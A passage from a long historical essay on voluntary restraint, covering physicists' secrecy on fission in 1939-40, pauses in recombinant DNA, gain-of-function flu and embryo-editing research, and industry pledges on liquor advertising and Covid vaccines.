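The French figure was too high, which made a chain reaction look easier than it was. Weart writes that it convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. In Britain, George Thomson decided to warn his government. In Germany, Georg Joos wrote to the Reich Ministry of Education, and on 24 April, two days after the French paper appeared, Paul Harteck and Wilhelm Groth wrote to the War Office about the prospect of a new, vastly more powerful explosive. The education ministry gathered a group of physicists before the end of the month, and the army started its own programme when war broke out in September.

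Physicists in two countries wrote to their governments independently within days, which is good evidence that the paper prompted the letters. It is much weaker evidence that Germany would have had no programme without the paper. Fission was a German discovery, and according to *An Early History of Heavy Water*, Hahn and Strassmann had suggested in January that it might release neutrons. In February, a Science Service headline mentioned an explosive chain reaction. *Nuclear Fission* (1986), a study of how people reacted to the discovery, describes the prospect of a bomb as "common knowledge" in 1939. In May, *Control of the Chain Reaction involved in Fission of the Uranium Nucleus* (Adler and von Halban, 1939) openly discussed the danger that a system rich in uranium might explode.

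Joliot's refusal had a larger effect than the publication of a single paper, because it also led to the publication of the Columbia estimates, which would otherwise have stayed in Mitchell's office. But a few laboratories could do the experiment quickly, and the Germans had the people to repeat it. Without the refusal, the German letters would probably have come some weeks or months later. Weart calls the failure of the campaign disastrous, which seems too strong, particularly because the same news also prompted the British to start work.

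### The revival in 1940

After war broke out, scientists in Britain, France and Germany stopped publishing on fission. At the end of October 1939 Joliot, Halban and Kowarski left a sealed envelope with the French Academy of Sciences, which secured their claim to be first without revealing what they had found. Weisskopf had proposed much the same arrangement to them in March.

Americans were still free to publish. President Roosevelt had set up a government committee on uranium after a letter from Albert Einstein, but it did nothing about secrecy. At one of its meetings in April 1940, an admiral suggested that the physicists might censor themselves. Szilard had already started in February, when he sent *Physical Review* a paper on how to run a chain reaction in uranium and carbon and asked Tate not to print it. He also used the paper to put pressure on the government, as he described in notes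 later collected as *America 1938 through November 1940*. Einstein wrote that the paper would appear in due course if officials were not interested, and the committee promptly met and asked Szilard to hold it back.

Fermi and his student Herbert Anderson had meanwhile measured how many neutrons carbon absorbs and found that it absorbs very few. This mattered because a reactor needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them, and carbon was the cheapest candidate. When Szilard asked Fermi not to publish the figure, Fermi lost his temper, but he kept quiet after Pegram asked him to. German scientists later got a figure that was far too high and turned to heavy water, which they never had enough of. Weart thinks that publication might conceivably have changed the course of the war, and this paper was much more worth suppressing than anything from 1939.

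In May Louis Turner of Princeton sent Szilard a paper predicting that uranium-238, the common form of uranium, would turn into a new element inside a reactor, and that this element, now called plutonium, would undergo fission. Szilard replied that his own paper was secret, hinting at an official policy that did not yet exist, and Turner agreed to wait. But on 15 June *Physical Review* printed a letter from Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson, at Berkeley, who had made neptunium, the first step on Turner's route. Physicists as far away as Britain protested. Leaving each author to judge what to withhold failed in this case because McMillan and Abelson had not seen that their result had anything to do with bombs.

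Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, was already setting up a better system. After long talks with Szilard and Eugene Wigner, he proposed a committee to review papers before publication at a meeting of the National Research Council that spring. Weart (1975), in *Gregory Breit*, recorded Breit's memory that some members were sceptical, and that he described his subcommittee's subject as isotopes to avoid mentioning uranium. Because some colleagues were prejudiced against Szilard, Breit left him out. Breit then wrote to journal editors, who agreed to send him doubtful papers. He mailed these to his subcommittee, whose members included Pegram and Wigner, and told the editors which ones to hold. The journals would eventually print the held papers with their original dates and an acknowledgement of each author's public spirit.

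Ernest Lawrence, the head of the Berkeley laboratory, wrote to Breit that he would have opposed such a procedure "as recently as six months ago", but now felt that the country was "essentially on a war basis". German troops were then chasing what remained of the French army. According to the National Academies' *The Academy in World War II*, 237 journals, covering every field that touched on defence, were cooperating within a year. Smyth wrote that the arrangement was entirely voluntary and nominally still applied in June 1945.

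Secrecy depended on voluntary restraint for a fairly short time. Columbia signed its first contract under the government's new defence research committee in November 1940, and as physicists moved into war work, the number of papers that reached Breit fell almost to nothing. The United States entered the war in December 1941. The voluntary arrangement was therefore mainly tested during the year and a half in which American physicists could still have published without breaking any rule, and they kept to it.

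The silence was itself a clue, however. In 1940 two Soviet physicists, Georgy Flerov and Konstantin Petrzhak, reported in *Physical Review* that uranium sometimes splits without any neutron hitting it. No American responded. JF Ptak Science Books, a bookseller's blog, quotes the Soviet physicist Igor Golovin as saying that this helped convince his colleagues that the Americans were working on a bomb. Golovin said so years afterwards, and Soviet spies supplied far better evidence, so it is hard to know how much the silence mattered. Szilard had drawn a similar inference in April 1940, when he wrote to Joliot that Germany was reportedly blocking publications on uranium and gave this as a reason to reconsider their own policy.

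### Why it held the second time

In 1939 Szilard needed physicists in at least four countries to trust one another, and one group's refusal stopped him. By June 1940 the war had made secrecy much easier to arrange. Britain and Germany were each keeping secrets for their own reasons, and Joliot's collaborators were escaping to England, so Breit needed to organise only the Americans. The Soviet Union was still an outsider, but its research was well behind.

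Editors made the agreement easier to run, because nearly all important American physics passed through Tate's office. Szilard had also recruited Tate in 1939, but at that time authors decided whether to hold their papers. Under Breit's system, an editor could send a paper to people who understood its significance even if its author did not. Breit also had a professorship and the backing of the National Research Council, while Szilard had been asking for favours from a hotel room. These advantages don't explain why Lawrence changed his mind, which he said had happened in the previous six months.

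The fall of France, unlike the bakers' festival, made it less attractive to abandon voluntary restraint. A physicist who published in 1940 might help Hitler get a weapon that could reach the physicist's own country, and he had less to gain from publishing because Breit had promised him credit later. Such a shock strengthens restraint by giving the members the same interest in keeping it, much as a higher risk of disaster does in Fudenberg and Koh's model. It did so only within each side, because the war that united American physicists against Germany also ended any chance of an agreement that included German physicists.

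Fear alone had not been enough to secure secrecy in March 1939, when the invasion of Czechoslovakia alarmed the French as much as it alarmed Weisskopf. Most of the people he was asking did not expect a bomb. Steven Shapin, reviewing a history of nuclear secrecy, notes that many scientists on both sides thought fission could not be turned into a weapon, or would be too costly to pursue in wartime. By the spring of 1940 they knew more about carbon and about uranium-235, the rare form that fissions most readily, so the danger looked more real. The war had also begun by then, and the record does not show which change mattered more, though Lawrence mentioned only the war. The biologists who asked colleagues to pause dangerous experiments from 1974 onwards had no common enemy.

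## Research pauses in biology, 1974 to 2026

In July 1974 eleven American biologists asked colleagues around the world to put off certain experiments with genes. The Time magazine article *Doomsday* compared the request with the physicists' attempt to keep fission research out of print in 1939. That attempt collapsed within weeks, but nobody has found a biologist who ignored the 1974 request. Biologists have tried to restrain their research twice more, on experiments that made bird flu more contagious and on changing the DNA of human embryos. The flu researchers kept their pause for a year and then ended it together, but one scientist defied the consensus on embryos and went to prison.

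### The letter and Asilomar

Recombinant DNA combines DNA from different organisms. In the 1970s, researchers made it by cutting out a gene with an enzyme and splicing it into a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that bacteria can copy. They then put the plasmid into bacteria, which copied the new gene every time they divided.

Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was among the first to worry about this. *Do Research Moratoria Work?*, a history that Cook-Deegan wrote for an American bioethics commission in 1997, describes an experiment that Berg proposed to a graduate student, Janet Mertz, in 1970. She would put DNA from SV40, a monkey virus, into bacteria. Mertz mentioned the plan at a summer course, and an instructor, Robert Pollack, telephoned Berg to talk him out of it. SV40 carries tumour genes, and the bacterium, *E. coli*, also lives in the human gut. Berg could not be sure his staff would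 be safe, so he gave up the experiment.

By 1973 Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer had made gene splicing much easier, and other laboratories wrote to ask for plasmids. According to Time, some of them were planning the same tumour virus experiment that Berg had dropped. The National Academy of Sciences asked Berg to lead a committee, whose members published a letter in *Science*, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1974), asking for a halt to two types of experiment. One would give bacteria antibiotic resistance, or an ability to make toxins, that they did not already have. The other would link DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer, to DNA that copies itself in bacteria. Scientists could still splice other animal genes into bacteria, though the committee advised them not to do so lightly. The committee admitted that the danger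 was only potential and that it had little evidence for it. It also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, to draw up guidelines, and called for an international meeting early the next year.

About 150 people, including 16 reporters, met in February 1975 at the Asilomar conference centre in California. Despite objections from some well-known participants, they agreed that most recombinant DNA work should go ahead behind barriers that matched its risk. The *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* describes physical barriers, such as air locks and filtered cabinets, and biological ones, meaning bacteria too weak to survive outside a laboratory. They continued to defer a few experiments, including any that used toxin genes or DNA from highly dangerous microbes. An NIH committee adopted their draft as interim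 rules on the day the meeting ended, and full guidelines followed in June 1976.

Berg and Singer (1995) recalled in *The recombinant DNA controversy* that everyone had observed the moratorium. Both had helped organise it, and no inspectors checked laboratories. But Cook-Deegan also knew of no violation before the NIH rules replaced the moratorium. A secret breach would have gained a biologist little, because scientists get credit for a result only when they publish it.

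The pause requested in the letter lasted only seven months and covered only two types of experiment. Biologists used the time to improve other techniques, such as DNA sequencing. *Incentives and Focus in University and Industrial Research* (Stern, 1995) refers to a two-year moratorium on recombinant DNA research, but that figure includes the 16 months between Asilomar and the guidelines, when interim rules already allowed most experiments.

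Few laboratories could do the work, and the people who ran the leading ones had signed the letter. Boyer and Cohen were on the committee, so anyone who wanted their plasmids had to ask a signatory. Joliot had told Szilard in 1939 that restraint would work only if every capable laboratory joined, and the biologists came much closer to that than the physicists had.

Funding gave the restraint some force. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* notes that NIH paid for the vast majority of the projects and could withdraw its support. This power mattered most after 1976, when there were written rules to enforce. Members of Congress also introduced 16 bills on recombinant DNA in the late 1970s, and Cambridge, Massachusetts, home to Harvard, halted the research for a time. Cook-Deegan thinks that biologists kept to the pause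 at first because they feared the hazard, and later because a breach could turn the public against the whole field. Their own laboratory staff would also have been the first to fall ill.

The guidelines also lasted because NIH kept loosening them. *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* (Johnson, 1982) lists revisions in 1978, twice in 1980 and in 1981, when NIH exempted work with the laboratory strain of *E. coli* used in about 80 percent of studies. That year David Baltimore, who had signed the 1974 letter, and a colleague proposed turning the remaining rules into a voluntary code with no penalties. The NIH committee instead voted 17 to 3 for a version that stayed binding on institutions with NIH money. This gradual loosening resembles the planned price cut in Rotemberg and Saloner's model, and it was possible because the biologists had several levels of containment. The evidence also justified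 it. Berg and Singer wrote that scientists had done millions of experiments in 20 years without any documented harm to public health.

### Insulin and the first companies

University scientists agreed to the 1974 pause, so it may be weak evidence of how an industry would behave. Nobody was selling anything made with recombinant DNA at the time, and the Asilomar participants noted that it had no practical application yet. In 1976, shortly before NIH issued its guidelines, Boyer and the venture capitalist Bob Swanson put up $1,000 to found Genentech, and an investment firm soon added $100,000. The company wanted to make human insulin in bacteria, since diabetics then depended on insulin from animals.

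Genentech had two university rivals in the effort to make human insulin, a group under Walter Gilbert at Harvard and another under William Rutter and Howard Goodman at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF). The university groups copied natural genes. For human genes the guidelines required the strictest containment, which few places outside military laboratories could provide. Gilbert's team therefore had to spend a month at Porton Down, a British military research centre. The UCSF researcher Axel Ullrich went to a laboratory in France owned by the drug company Eli Lilly, where his experiments failed, partly because his samples had become contaminated on the journey. Genentech's scientists built the insulin gene from chemicals, and because the rules did not cover synthetic DNA, they could work in a rented warehouse in South San Francisco. Genentech made human insulin first, in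 1978, and earned royalties from Lilly.

The exemption for synthetic genes was reasonable on safety grounds. Berg's committee had worried that fragments of animal DNA might carry hidden tumour viruses, and a gene that chemists assemble unit by unit contains only what they put in it. But the exemption also decided the race in favour of Genentech, whose method the rules did not restrict. Genentech could win without breaking the rules, just as Japanese car makers could build cars in America without exceeding their export quota.

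The UCSF group broke the rules early in 1977, while working on rat insulin. Ullrich used a plasmid that the NIH committee had approved but the NIH director had not yet certified. Cook-Deegan concludes that this began as a misunderstanding. But Ullrich heard at a laboratory meeting on 4 February that the plasmid was uncertified, and he still had the cloned gene in that plasmid in March. He then destroyed the bacteria and repeated the work with a certified plasmid that was less safe. In May the heads of the laboratory announced the first cloning of a mammalian gene without mentioning the breach, which *Science* exposed in September. After Senate hearings and two investigations, neither NIH nor the university took any further action. In the 1990s, when the university was suing Lilly over its insulin patent, the judge found facts that the investigators had missed.

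The guidelines never bound private companies. In 1980 a senator proposed a law requiring them to report their work to the government, but Congress did not act on it. Johnson reports that most companies chose to comply with the guidelines anyway. By then the rules were getting looser every year, so complying was getting easier, and companies that complied gave Congress less reason to intervene. This is some evidence that an industry will follow a scientists' code if the code leaves it free to make its product. No one asked these companies to give up insulin. Cook-Deegan doubts that even the academic scientists would have tolerated much more, and thinks that heavier or less flexible guidelines would have led to more breaches.

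### A flu outbreak and a series of accidents

In 2011 two groups of virologists altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could pass through the air between ferrets, the animals that researchers use to study how flu spreads in people. Ron Fouchier led one group in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka the other, mainly in Wisconsin. Scientists call such work gain-of-function research because the virus gains an ability. H5N1 had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it, but it did not spread from person to person. The researchers wanted to learn which mutations to look out for in nature, but the new virus might escape, or somebody might copy it on purpose. A US advisory board asked *Science* and *Nature* to leave out key details of the studies, then changed its mind in March 2012.

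On 20 January 2012 Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 colleagues announced that they would stop making H5N1 more transmissible in mammals for 60 days. CIDRAP, a University of Minnesota research centre, reported in *Researchers announce pause in controversial H5N1 studies* (2012) that Fouchier acknowledged they were worried the government might step in. "It's a pity that it has come to this," he said. NIH, which had paid for both studies, also promised to observe the pause. Michael Osterholm, a member of the advisory board, doubted that anyone could agree on international rules in 60 days.

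The researchers extended their pause on H5N1 transmission research. After almost eight months, Fouchier, García-Sastre and Kawaoka (2012) argued in *The pause on avian H5N1 influenza virus transmission research* that scientists whose governments had approved the work should resume it. The signatories ended the pause in January 2013, a year after it began. According to Scientific American's *Research into Contagious Bird Flu Starts After Moratorium*, Kawaoka said at a press conference that the virus that spread between ferrets had needed only nine mutations and that two of them were already circulating in the wild.

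The pause lasted six times as long as planned, but it set back its leaders, Fouchier and Kawaoka, less than that suggests. They had already done the disputed experiments, and the journals published them during the pause. They had the credit, and any rival who might have overtaken them had also paused. Both depended on NIH funding, so neither could have resumed work early without the agency finding out.

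Within weeks of the restart, people in China began dying of another bird flu, H7N9. By August doctors had recorded 134 infections and 43 deaths. CIDRAP's *Scientists air topics for H7N9 gain-of-function research* describes a letter of 7 August 2013 in which 22 scientists, again including Fouchier and Kawaoka, set out the experiments they considered most urgent. Some would make H7N9 more transmissible or test how it might become resistant to drugs. The same day, the US government announced an extra review for experiments of this kind. The editors of *Nature* accepted that the research had long-term value but saw little immediate benefit to public health, and Osterholm thought that researchers were overselling the benefits. The outbreak did not break the H5N1 pause, which had already ended, but it gave researchers an argument for doing the kind of experiments on H7N9 that they had paused for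 a year on H5N1.

The next shock, a series of safety lapses at American government laboratories in 2014, had the opposite effect. The laboratories shipped live anthrax that was supposed to be dead, found forgotten vials of smallpox virus, and contaminated a mild flu strain with H5N1. None of them was enhancing a virus at the time, according to *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* (Epstein, 2025). But if the country's best laboratories could make such mistakes, laboratories working with enhanced viruses could too. A new group of scientists called for a halt to creating potential pandemic viruses until somebody had measured the risks. Fouchier and Kawaoka joined a rival group that said the work was safe and essential. On 17 October the White House stopped funding experiments expected to make flu, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or more transmissible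 in mammals.

An experiment on a dangerous virus is worth doing if its expected benefit is greater than the chance of an escape multiplied by the harm an escape would do. The H7N9 outbreak raised the expected benefit, because scientists would be studying a virus that was already killing people. The accidents raised estimates of the chance of escape and left the benefit unchanged, so two events barely a year apart pushed the field in opposite directions. It also mattered who responded. The first to speak after the outbreak were researchers who wanted to do the experiments, while the first after the accidents was the government, which paid for the experiments and would also have been blamed for an escape.

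The funding pause had a waiver for work that was "urgently necessary" to protect public health or national security, but only the head of a funding agency could grant it. The pause lasted until December 2017, when the US health department replaced it with case-by-case review. In the next seven years the department reviewed four proposals. It approved two with changes, paid for only the safer part of the third, and rejected the fourth. Epstein finds the number suspiciously low. In one survey of biosafety staff, 63 of 361 said that their institutions did research that might create such viruses. Either many of those 63 misunderstood the definition or most of the work was escaping review.

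Covid-19 renewed the dispute. Some people thought the pandemic showed why scientists should study dangerous viruses before they spread, while others thought a laboratory in Wuhan might have started it. Epstein writes that there is no definitive evidence either way. In May 2025 President Trump ordered a new halt to federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research until the government had a stricter policy. Like every earlier American rule on the subject, the halt applied only to work the government paid for, so privately funded laboratories could continue.

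### He Jiankui

A change to the DNA of an embryo reaches every cell of the body, including the eggs or sperm, so the person's children can inherit it. For decades, the restraints on such changes covered something nobody could do well. In the United States, the NIH committee that reviewed gene therapy said it would not "at present" consider proposals for inherited changes. Germany made such changes a crime. In 2012 scientists showed how to use CRISPR, a system that guides a cutting enzyme to a chosen stretch of DNA. Within three years a Chinese group had used it on human embryos that could not have developed into babies.

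In December 2015 Baltimore chaired an international summit in Washington hosted by the American, British and Chinese scientific academies. The organisers concluded that it would be irresponsible to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo until researchers had settled the safety questions and there was broad agreement in society about the proposed use. They said basic research could continue. They set no date and named nobody to decide when the conditions had been met. The same month, Congress barred the US Food and Drug Administration from considering any trial of edited embryos, and it has renewed the ban in later budgets.

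On 25 November 2018, days before a second summit opened in Hong Kong, news broke that He Jiankui, a biophysicist at a university in Shenzhen, had created the first gene-edited babies, twin girls whose father had HIV. He had tried to disable CCR5, a gene that most strains of the virus need to enter human cells. Clinics could already prevent a father from passing on HIV by washing his sperm, so the girls had little to gain. The edits also did not exactly reproduce the natural mutation that protects some people, and they may not have reached every cell.

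Almost everyone at the summit condemned the experiment. The university dismissed He Jiankui in January 2019. That December a Shenzhen court convicted him of practising medicine illegally in pursuit of fame and profit, and sentenced him to three years in prison and a fine of 3 million yuan, about $430,000. Two colleagues received lighter sentences. His defection later led China to make implanting an edited embryo a specific crime, just as Robert Cuse's defection led to a law in the United States in 1937.

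In March 2019, 45 years after Berg's first letter, he and 17 other scientists and ethicists, from seven countries in all, proposed a moratorium in *Nature*. They wanted governments to promise not to allow any births from edited embryos for a fixed period, perhaps five years. After that, a country could permit a particular use if it first gave notice, explained its reasons and allowed time for debate. No government adopted the plan in that form, but a survey published in 2020 found that about 75 countries already prohibited the practice and none expressly allowed it.

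The strongest argument against a formal ban is that it may stop something nobody had in mind. Cook-Deegan made this point in 1997 about mitochondria, the small structures in a cell that carry a few genes, which a child inherits from its mother. Doctors might replace a mother's faulty mitochondria with a donor's, and any daughter would pass the change on, so a broad ban on inheritable genetic changes would cover the treatment. Britain had to change its law in 2015 to allow it, and in 2025 doctors in Newcastle reported the births of eight children following the treatment. A moratorium with a fixed end avoids some of the difficulty because governments have to reconsider the question.

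### Punished and rewarded defectors

By the end of 2025, the only other publicly reported birth from an edited embryo was a third child from He Jiankui's own experiment. His punishment may have deterred everyone else, and the other breaches in the record give some support to this.

| Who broke ranks | What they gained | What it cost them | What others did |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Press and INS, 1935 | Radio clients, 212 for UP by 1938 | Almost nothing | AP let members sell sponsored news in 1939 |
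| Robert Cuse, 1936 | $720,000 of aircraft goods shipped | Licences for the rest | Other dealers took orders at once |
| UCSF insulin group, 1977 | Credit, after a legal repeat | Bad press, later trouble in a patent suit | Guidelines held |
| Martin Cline, 1980 | No medical success | His post as chairman, several grants | Later researchers waited for review |
| He Jiankui, 2018 | No medical success | His job, three years in prison | No known imitators by the end of 2025 |

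Cline, a doctor at the University of California, Los Angeles, put recombinant DNA into two patients with an inherited blood disease, one in Israel and one in Italy, without the approvals that American rules required. He resigned as chairman of his department and lost several grants early. For three years he had to attach the report on his misconduct to new grant applications. Cook-Deegan thought the penalty fitted the offence, because Cline lost the reputation he had probably wanted. NIH then set up a public review of gene therapy, which had considered 149 proposals by the end of 1996.

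Punishment cannot fully explain why the guidelines survived, however, because the UCSF group got off lightly. Biologists who wanted to clone genes could do so legally within months, so breaking the guidelines saved them little time. The same was true of gene therapy once a review process existed. People are more tempted to copy a defector when the rules offer no legal way to get the same result. The Biltmore plan, for example, gave radio stations no legal way to sell news to a sponsor.

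Others also had little reason to copy Cline and He Jiankui, because neither had helped a patient. Couples who carry a genetic disease can usually have healthy children by testing embryos and choosing an unaffected one, so few of them need editing. Had the twins been cured of something, He Jiankui might still have gone to prison, but parents would have been asking other doctors to do the same. His case shows that others do not copy a failure that is punished, but no successful experiment has yet tested the norm.

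The Russian biologist Denis Rebrikov came closest to following He Jiankui. In 2019 he said he planned to implant edited embryos, at first to prevent HIV infection and then inherited deafness. The health ministry called the idea premature, and he did not go ahead. He Jiankui left prison in 2022 and opened a new laboratory in Beijing. He has since spoken of editing embryos to prevent Alzheimer's disease, though he says he would not start a pregnancy.

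Investors entered the field in 2025. In May, two scientific societies for gene and cell therapy and the Alliance for Regenerative Medicine, which represents companies in that business, called for a ten-year international moratorium on inherited editing. These companies sell treatments that change the DNA of existing patients, and a scandal over babies could damage them all, so the industry had its own reason to want restraint. But a few new companies had none of that business to protect. Manhattan Genomics, which the entrepreneur Cathy Tie co-founded in New York, said it wanted to correct disease genes in embryos. In the autumn, a San Francisco company called Preventive announced it had raised about $30 million. *The Wall Street Journal* reported that its backers included Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and Brian Armstrong, the head of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, and that it had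 looked at countries where the work might be legal, including the United Arab Emirates. Preventive said it would do safety research first and would not rush into a pregnancy. Neither company had announced a pregnancy by the end of 2025.

A penalty like Cline's would matter much less to such a company, because it does not need university posts or government grants. Preventive's funding was about 70 times He Jiankui's fine, and its investors can lose only what they put in. Prison would still frighten the people who do the work, but only in countries where the work is a crime, which it is not in the United States. American law keeps edited embryos out of clinical trials by barring the regulator from reviewing the application, but it does not stop a company from taking its patients abroad.

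## Two pledges that held under pressure: liquor advertising and Covid vaccines

American distillers kept advertisements for whisky, gin and vodka off radio from 1936 and off television from 1948, and did so until 1996, although they stood to gain from broadcast advertising as brewers and winemakers did. In September 2020 nine drug companies promised not to rush a Covid vaccine to market, and they waited for trial results even though a successful vaccine was worth billions of dollars. Breaking either promise would have been less profitable than it seemed, because television stations could refuse to sell a distiller airtime and regulators could refuse to let a drug company sell its vaccine.

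### How the distillers' ban worked

Prohibition, the national ban on alcohol, ended in December 1933. The distillers then chose to stay off the radio, but nobody wrote down why. In *Furor Brewing Over Seagram Plan for More TV Liquor Ads*, an October 1996 article in The Christian Science Monitor, a spokeswoman for their trade body said that they were on shaky political ground and offered their voluntary ban as an olive branch. When television arrived, they treated it as "radio with pictures" and stayed off it too.

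The government had also threatened stations' licences. In 1934 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which issues them, warned that stations ignoring the many listeners who did not drink would face a hearing before renewal. *Alcohol Advertising over the Public Airwaves* (Borrell, 2000), a study of how radio managers choose advertisements, reports that the FCC had dropped this policy in practice by 1950. Congress then held hearings on a legal ban, and the distillers adopted a tougher code to head it off.

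The trade body had little power over its members. Its successor, the Distilled Spirits Council of the United States (DISCUS), ran a board that heard complaints about advertisements and could urge companies to change or withdraw them. DISCUS's *Semi Annual Code Report* for late 2005 claims that members had complied with every decision for decades, but that is the industry's own account.

Broadcasters did more to enforce the ban. The code of the National Association of Broadcasters (NAB) barred stations from accepting advertisements for hard liquor. The trade weekly Television Digest reported in 1958 that 60 percent of television stations and 19 percent of radio stations had signed the code, and that the NAB believed nearly all the others followed it on liquor. Many stations had also promised the FCC, when applying for licences, that they would follow the code, according to Broadcast Law Blog's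 *Will You Drink to That* (2007), so breaking it could cause them trouble with the regulator. Stations also feared that liquor commercials would provoke Congress into banning beer and wine commercials.

These fears stopped several early attempts to break the ban. In 1958 a Boston radio station dropped its vodka commercials after the NAB's president criticised it. Another station, WOMT in Wisconsin, announced it would take liquor advertisements and then backed down. In a survey at an NAB conference, 65 percent of broadcasters approved of WOMT's plan, but only 9 percent took such advertisements themselves.

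In 1961 Publicker Industries, a Philadelphia distiller that had never joined the trade body, bought airtime to advertise a bourbon on about 30 stations and a second whiskey in more than 20 markets. Broadcasting Telecasting's *Hard liquor advertising on radio-tv* (1961) reported that the stations were mostly small. Some stations that refused the commercials said they saw nothing wrong with them but had signed the code.

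Three years later WQXR, the *New York Times*'s radio station, said it would ignore the NAB rule after 10:30 at night, and Time reported that a Scotch brand and the distiller Schenley bought all the available slots, worth up to $70,000 a year. But the Scotch importer advertised a liqueur instead, and Schenley withdrew its commercials at the last minute, according to the advertising magazine Sponsor (1964). A bill against broadcast liquor advertising was pending in the Senate.

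The ban also cost the distillers little. They could still advertise in magazines and on billboards, and their sales grew until 1979. In 1970 spirits had 44 percent of the American alcohol market and beer had 45 percent. Brewers had been advertising on the air for more than 30 years by then, but they had not visibly taken the distillers' trade. Few if any of the distillers' customers were going without whisky because of the ban, so it is weak evidence about whether companies would give up selling their main product.

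### Seagram breaks ranks

Spirits sales fell from about 200 million cases in 1979 to 135 million in 1996, while beer and wine sales rose by 5 percent. Analysts attributed the decline to healthier habits, stricter drink-driving laws and a taste for weaker drinks, so it is unclear how much the advertising ban contributed. Seagram, one of the largest distillers, thought television advertising could help. Thomas Hemphill's article *Harmonizing Alcohol Ads* (*Regulation*, 1998) describes a 27-page Seagram memorandum from autumn 1995 that proposed gradually moving ads onto cable and local stations without an announcement. The company expected many stations to refuse because brewers spent $626 million on television in 1995 and stations would not want to risk losing that revenue.

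Seagram advertised Crown Royal whisky on cable in March 1996, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Other News* (1996), and on KRIS-TV in Corpus Christi, Texas, in June. In *The President's Radio Address* of 15 June, President Clinton asked distillers to "get back to the ban". Two other companies soon followed Seagram. On 7 November the DISCUS policy board, whose eight members represented about 90 percent of American spirits sales, voted unanimously to drop the ban. DISCUS's president complained that staying off the air had made spirits seem worse than beer or wine, according to the Roanoke Times' *Liquor Makers Repeal Ad Ban* (1996).

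The ban collapsed within five months of the Texas commercial, but there had been no sudden event. Sales had been falling for 17 years. In May 1996 a Supreme Court ruling made it harder for governments to restrict truthful advertising, and Hemphill calls it a major stimulus for the November vote. The ruling cannot explain Seagram's decision, because the memorandum and the first commercial both came before it.

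Seagram also had little to fear from the usual punishment for a defector, retaliation by rivals, because all the distillers hoped their commercials would win drinkers back from beer. The remaining deterrent was the prospect of a law against liquor advertising, but after the court's ruling a complete ban would probably not have survived a challenge.

### The broadcasters hold out

Seagram still could not buy time on national television. ABC, CBS and Fox refused liquor commercials, and NBC let its stations decide but advised them not to run the ads. In 1998 Seagram was still relying on independent stations in smaller markets, according to the Los Angeles Times (1998).

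Hemphill thinks the broadcasters' motives were economic. They feared losing beer advertising, and Robert Johnson, who headed a cable company, said the networks also did not want to anger the FCC's chairman while he was deciding whether to charge them for new digital channels. In April 1997 they got the channels free, at a cost to the Treasury of as much as $10 billion. Borrell's survey of 191 radio managers in December 1997 suggests otherwise. Most took beer and wine advertisements but not spirits. The manager's ethical values were the best predictor of the policy, and the station's economic position predicted little. But the managers were describing their own values, and they ran local radio stations, which had less to lose in Washington than a network did.

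A gatekeeper, someone whose cooperation a defector needs, can protect an agreement that its members could not protect alone. In the repeated-game model, four bakeries that value a pound next period at 80 pence can keep their agreement through a festival that raises trade to 1.33 times its normal level. If they sell through market stalls and the stallholders turn away half of a defector's bread, the agreement can last through a festival with 4 times normal trade. If the stallholders turn away three quarters, cheating never pays, however large the festival, because a defector sells no more than it would have sold by staying loyal.

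Broadcasters that act as gatekeepers can also be tempted to abandon restraint. In December 2001, during an advertising slump, NBC signed a multimillion-dollar contract with the American arm of Diageo, the world's largest liquor distributor. The network planned to run four months of messages about responsible drinking before any product commercials. Politicians, campaigners and brewers objected, and in March 2002 NBC dropped the plan after leaders of the House and Senate commerce committees asked it to, as CBS News' *NBC Is Back On The Wagon* reported.

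The distillers turned to cable. Cable channels did not need FCC licences, so the government had much less hold over them. The table combines figures from Radio World, the Center on Alcohol Marketing and Youth's *Advertising Expenditures on Cable Television* (2008) and Schultz (2012), in *Hard Time*. Their methods differ, so the trend is more reliable than any single comparison.

| Year | Spirits advertising on television | Coverage | Source |
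|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | $20 million | All television | Radio World |
| 2001 | $5.2 million | Cable only | Center on Alcohol Marketing and Youth |
| 2003 | $33.9 million | Cable only | Center on Alcohol Marketing and Youth |
| 2006 | $139.7 million | Cable only | Center on Alcohol Marketing and Youth |
| 2010 | $142 million | All television | Schultz |
| 2011 | $141 million | All television | Schultz |

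In 2000, four years after distillers dropped their pledge, they spent only about 6 percent of their $377 million advertising budget on television and radio. That spending grew after NBC's retreat, and in 2011 cable still received more than 90 percent of the television money. CBS, ABC and NBC began accepting late-night liquor commercials in 2011 and 2012. The networks had held out for 15 years after the distillers gave up, but by then a distiller could reach a national audience without them.

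### The vaccine makers' pledge

On 8 September 2020 the heads of AstraZeneca, BioNTech, GlaxoSmithKline, Johnson & Johnson, Merck, Moderna, Novavax, Pfizer and Sanofi signed a joint statement, which Pfizer published as the *COVID-19 Vaccine Maker Pledge*. They promised to put the safety of vaccinated people first, to keep to scientific and ethical standards in their trials, and to work towards a sufficient supply. The promise that restrained them was to seek approval or emergency authorisation only after a Phase 3 trial had shown that the vaccine was safe and effective. In such a trial, researchers randomly assign tens of thousands of volunteers to receive the vaccine or a placebo and compare how many in each group fall ill.

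The signatories named no minimum effectiveness and no penalty. They also did not promise to wait for the scheduled end of a trial, so a company could apply early if its results were good enough. Dyer (2020) reported in the medical journal BMJ that this disappointed some public health advocates.

Other countries had already approved or begun using vaccines that had not completed a Phase 3 trial. China approved one for its armed forces in June and began giving others to selected workers in July. Russia registered its Sputnik V vaccine on 11 August after testing it on 76 people, and said that 20 countries had asked for more than a billion doses.

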